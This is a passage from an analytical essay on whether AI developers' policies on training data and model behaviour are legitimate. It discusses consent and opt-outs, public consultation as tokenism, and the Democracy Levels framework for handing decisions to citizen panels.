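Altman credited feedback from users, rightholders and other groups for the policy change. The studios also had lawyers, valuable characters and licences to sell, so the policy probably changed within three days more because of their bargaining power than because of new evidence about what the public wanted. An illustrator with a few thousand followers could have made the same complaint in September with much less effect.

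Illustrators also face a harder problem than studios do, because copyright protects a character much more readily than a style. They therefore depend on how the developer words its own rules. In March 2025, users of ChatGPT's new image generator turned family photos into scenes resembling the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. OpenAI said that it blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles. This allowed the Ghibli style, even though the studio's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, whose drawings did much to define it, was still alive at 84.

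A ban on imitating living artists also overrides artists who would enjoy the attention or accept a fee. The approach OpenAI promised for characters would suit them better. Applied to artists, it would let a model imitate a named living artist only if that artist agrees, on terms the artist can set. Public consultation could then help with questions that no single artist can answer, such as how long protection should last after an artist's death and when a style belongs to a whole movement.

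## What would make the resulting policy legitimate?

A training policy is legitimate if people who dislike it still have good reason to accept that the developer was entitled to make it. Whether the developer is entitled to use people's data depends mainly on whether they can refuse and whether it honours their refusals. Its entitlement to set rules for the model's behaviour depends on whether the people affected by that behaviour have any real influence over the rules. The two groups are often different, so a developer has to justify its use of data and its rules for the model separately.

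### Legality, popularity and good results

A legal policy can still lack legitimacy. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) predicts that even if US courts eventually decide that fair use covers most AI training, a great many volunteers who helped build Wikipedia and similar projects will still feel wronged. That seems likely, although some Wikipedia volunteers may mind less than novelists do, because Wikipedia's licence lets others reuse their text.

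Popularity and good results aren't enough to make a policy legitimate. A majority of 55 creators has no authority to license the work of the 45 who refuse, and a surgeon has no right to perform an operation that the patient has refused, even if it cures the patient.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, distinguish two reasons for accepting a decision we disagree with. We defer to a pilot or a surgeon because they probably know better, and we accept an election result because the procedure was fair, even if we think the voters were wrong. An AI company has no special expertise in whether a novelist should let her novel be used for training, so it needs a fair procedure.

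Political scientists who study the European Union often divide legitimacy into parts. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input (participation by the people) from output (how well the results serve them). Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added the quality of the process, including its openness and accountability. When a developer chooses a default for people who haven't stated a preference, input is who gets a say, process is whether outsiders can see how the developer decided, and output is how the default affects creators, users and the public.

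A developer might argue that its policy is legitimate solely because useful models benefit many people. Scharpf's work gives this argument some support. According to Moravcsik and Sangiovanni in *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the EU*, he noted that democracies delegate many decisions to bodies such as central banks, prosecutors and constitutional courts. But a central bank gets its task from a public authority that can change it, and no public authority asked an AI company to decide what happens to other people's photographs. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* makes a related point about AI in health care, that efficiency alone can't justify harm to patients' autonomy or their access to care.

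### Four views of who may decide

On the strictest view, a developer may use people's work only if they have actually agreed. This suits a novel with one author, but agreement means little if people can't realistically refuse, as may happen when jobs are scarce. One employee interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* said of the company, "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training".

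Genuine consent doesn't guarantee a fair result. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a medical system trained on records from public hospitals in poorer communities and then used in private facilities with wealthier patients. Even if every patient whose records it used had agreed, they would have taken the privacy risk mostly for other people's benefit.

A more inclusive principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle to argue that communities should help govern the AI systems that shape their lives. The principle would give a say to chatbot users and to illustrators who lose commissions, even if none of their own work is in the training data. But it doesn't settle how much say each person should have. A popular image generator affects millions of people slightly and some illustrators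 severely, so if everyone had one vote, the illustrators would have little influence.

Steingrüber and Baum raise two further problems in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025). Any vote or discussion needs rules, and some people may reasonably reject those rules too. People with very different values may also agree on very little. For instance, creators overwhelmingly agree that developers should ask them before using their work, but that doesn't settle what to do with the work of those who don't reply.

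Philosophers influenced by John Rawls look for principles that people could accept despite their different values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers whether people already agree on some principles, though for different reasons, with human rights as the main candidate. He also considers what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society.

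Human rights do not clearly settle how data should be used in AI training. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in the benefits of science, which Mushkani and colleagues cite as a precedent for their proposal. But the same article also protects authors' moral and material interests in their work.

The veil of ignorance is more helpful. Someone who might turn out to be a novelist or a chatbot user would probably want developers to honor refusals, because leaving out one novel barely affects users and can matter a great deal to its author. They might also want developers to pay, since Gabriel thinks people in this position might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Choosing a default for people who express no preference is harder, because nobody has good estimates of the harm from wrongly including or excluding someone.

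In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that AI should follow principles that come from a fair process and that developers can justify to the people affected. They think it isn't enough for a model to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. Not every product needs to meet this demanding standard. In a 2022 essay, Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, applied a similar standard to AI that helps shape society's basic institutions. That might include a chatbot that schools and courts rely on, but probably not a wallpaper pattern generator.

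A fourth view is that a private company may set its own terms within the law as long as people can leave. Steingrüber and Baum explain its appeal with examples. A supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce customers who can easily shop elsewhere, and the same goes for a bowling club with a strict dress code. A chatbot that refuses a request doesn't coerce someone who can use another, but it might if it became the standard way to shop or work.

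This is a reasonable defence against complaints from users, but authors aren't customers. A novelist who has never used a chatbot can't get her book out of the training data by switching to another company's product. She can only withdraw it by refusing permission and having the developer comply. So even the view most favourable to developers requires an opt-out that works.

### Does contributing data earn a say over the model?

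Some creators may want a say in how a model behaves because their work helped to build it. Mushkani and colleagues argue that data is socially produced and that communities should own and manage it collectively. In a survey reported in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), people often named those who supplied the training data as possible rightholders in the resulting art. But the survey was about copyright, so it doesn't show that people would let contributors control a model.

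One objection is that each contribution is tiny. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a few data points probably make no significant difference to a model's performance, so someone who threatens to withhold their data has almost no bargaining power. A supporter can correctly reply that the contributions matter enormously together, much as votes do, but this supports a claim by all the contributors as a group. For a model trained on the web, that group includes a large part of the public, so the argument favours consulting the public over giving professional authors extra votes.

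Another objection is that people who learn from a writer don't normally owe that writer any control over their work. A novelist, for example, doesn't give the writers she has read a vote on her plots. Supporters of contributors can answer that AI companies operate on a different scale. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* acknowledges that people have always profited from shared culture, for instance by making films about Sherlock Holmes, but argues that only AI does so on an industrial scale. Scale matters because no novelist could flood the market with imitations of everyone she has read. But it is a better argument for payment or limits on imitation than for giving contributors a vote on everything the model does.

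Competition from a model gives creators a stake in it, but it isn't a reason to favour contributors. An illustrator who kept all her work out of the training data can lose the same commissions as one whose work is in it, and both have a claim because the model affects them.

Contributors have a much stronger claim to decide what a model does when its output represents them in particular. If a model makes pictures in a photographer's style or sings in a musician's voice, that person has a better claim than anyone else to decide whether it should. The photographer has no similar claim over the model's medical advice, because patients and other users bear the consequences if the advice is wrong.

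Contribution also counts for more when a small group supplies most of the data. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that the Serpentine, a London gallery, built with 15 UK choirs for an exhibition. The choirs consented to training, and the project had a data steward and a governance framework. Yet the choirs don't decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition. Fifteen choirs could easily vote on those questions, and each contributed enough to deserve a vote.

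A developer can also promise contributors such rights. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests giving people an ownership stake or governance rights in return for feedback that improves a model. Their claim would then rest on the developer's promise, so nobody would need to work out how much influence a single contribution had.

### Why neither permission can replace the other

Suppose a developer trains on the work of the 45 creators who refused, then asks a perfectly representative assembly to write the model's rules of behaviour. The assembly may write excellent rules that users have good reason to accept. But the 45 creators still have the same complaint, because the assembly had no authority to waive their refusals. It could recommend compensating them or training a new model without their work, which would at least respond to the complaint.

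Suppose another developer trains only on work whose authors have all agreed and been paid, but makes its chatbot hide criticism of the company from users. The users have a complaint about the chatbot even though the authors have none about their data. The authors' consent doesn't resolve that complaint, because they had no authority to accept the rule on users' behalf.

Authors who consent to training may also have little idea what they are helping to make. Schuster and Kilov make a similar point about people who supply moral judgements for training AI. In a referendum on whether past substance abuse should affect a patient's place on a transplant waiting list, voters know what each option means. People whose judgements train a system to rank patients don't know what rule it will learn or how their answers will affect it. This applies even more clearly to novelists, because their books aren't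 judgements about chatbots.

Steingrüber and Baum reply that Schuster and Kilov have misunderstood what these training methods are for. They argue that the methods are meant to build values into a model, and that experts or the public can choose those values separately. This seems right, but it also means that consent to training doesn't settle which values the model should be given.

### Consultation without power

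Developers can consult the public about behaviour and still make every decision themselves. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder of citizen participation" that runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle, among the forms she considered tokenism. *The urban right to AI* (2026) also treats user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as tokenism if they give people no enforceable influence. Some critics call this "participation washing", which *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes as using participation to manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review which found that most participatory AI projects in research inform or consult people rather than share control with them.

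*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines how this happens in 22 documents about US public agencies. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county reported holding six meetings about the project, but the outside participants it named were mostly professionals, such as service providers and a family court judge. None of the documents showed the families taking part. In Detroit, campaigners spent years opposing police use of facial recognition, including at several council hearings, but the council renewed the contract.

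Oakland, California, gave the public more power. Its council can approve new surveillance technology only after considering advice from a privacy commission and deciding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Even there, the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents the commission had requested.

Pandey and Saxena argue that official records tend to leave out the objections that would constrain an agency most, such as a demand not to use a system at all. They chose their three cases to show different versions of the problem, so we can't infer from them how common it is. The point also applies to AI companies. OpenAI asked people to rank chatbot answers, but people can't use a ranking to say that the company should never have trained on certain books, and a fair consultation has to let them say so.

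*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger showing whether and how people's input changed a system. The paper acknowledges that organisations might focus on filling in the ledger's fields instead of sharing power, so it calls for independent oversight.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) criticises Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude on similar grounds. Abiri praises the document's seriousness but argues that publishing it doesn't make the company accountable to the people it affects. He also complains that Anthropic showed in a 2023 experiment that the public could help write such rules, then ignored the evidence. That is slightly too harsh, since Anthropic adopted one principle from the experiment for Claude 3. He is still right to distinguish transparency from legitimacy, because people can read the constitution but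 have no power to change it.

A consultation can influence a decision even if nobody has to follow the result. The UK government dropped its preferred copyright exception after few respondents supported it. But creators had the support of newspapers and members of parliament, and a panel of chatbot users would find it harder to pressure a company.

Abiri's own proposal, in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), goes much further. It suggests that citizens in each jurisdiction help write a constitution, and that the law require or strongly encourage developers to train all models on it. This would give the rules a public mandate, but it could also leave people who disagree with the rules no other chatbot to use. For this reason, Steingrüber and Baum want safeguards against AI systems that are too uniform. A short public constitution that covered only the most harmful behaviour would leave more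 room for choice.

### How much authority could a developer hand over?

A developer has several options between consulting the public and giving it full control. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets them out in its Democracy Levels framework, which grades how much decision-making power an organisation has transferred to a democratic process. The paper focuses mainly on panels of people chosen by lot to represent a population, who hear evidence and discuss it before deciding.

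The table applies the framework's six levels to training policy. The framework has no specific requirements for opt-out numbers or appeals, so the duties in the last column are suggestions for meeting its general criteria of legibility and accountability. Each level includes the duties of the levels below it.

| Level | Who decides | What the developer should provide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer alone | The policy, and how many people saw the choice, agreed, refused or didn't answer |
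| 1 | The developer, after hearing a panel's advice | The advice in full, and reasons for rejecting any of it |
| 2 | The panel, unless the developer uses a veto procedure set in advance | The grounds for a veto, and an appeal to someone outside the company |
| 3 | The panel, as long as its decision is feasible | A binding commitment, and an independent check on any claim that a decision isn't feasible |
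| 4 | The panel, which meets automatically when certain conditions arise | A review at fixed intervals and before each major training run |
| 5 | Public bodies that also control when and how panels meet | Separate bodies to make rules, hear appeals and change the procedure |

By this measure, developers have handed over very little decision-making power. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's public constitution experiment at level 1, and say it could have reached level 2 if the company had set in advance its criteria for accepting or rejecting the results. OpenAI's study also belongs at level 1, because its own reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. Most developers haven't even done what the table suggests for level 0. Publishing opt-out numbers would take almost no effort, yet none of the six big US chatbot companies appears to do so.

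A higher level isn't necessarily more democratic. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 when it decides individual posts, because those decisions are binding. But Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative or badly informed panel could bind a developer to a poor decision. Several of them work for the AI & Democracy Foundation, which promotes the framework, so their caution about the higher levels is reassuring.

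They think the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects third parties who can't easily avoid its effects, and those effects are large enough to make sharing power worthwhile. The default for people who haven't stated a preference meets all these conditions. Level 2 would be a sensible start for it, because the developer could still veto an unworkable rule but would have to explain why. Creators who have joined a licence could set a standard fee at level 3, since the result would bind only those who stay. The choice of software for matching copies of a photograph can remain at level 0. At every level, each person's right to refuse should stay outside the panel's control.

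Appeals matter because even a good rule will go wrong in particular cases. The photographer might find that the developer missed a refusal, or that it treated the magazine's permission as hers. Someone outside the company should be able to order it to leave the portrait out of the training data for its next model and pay for the past use.

Periodic reviews should look at how the developer has applied the rules as well as how they are worded. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a concrete case. Even a binding rule to honour every rightholder's refusal would leave the developer to judge who the rightholder is. Reviewers should also examine the model's answers to real users, because Razeghi shows that audits can miss failures if they use responses unlike those the model produces in practice.
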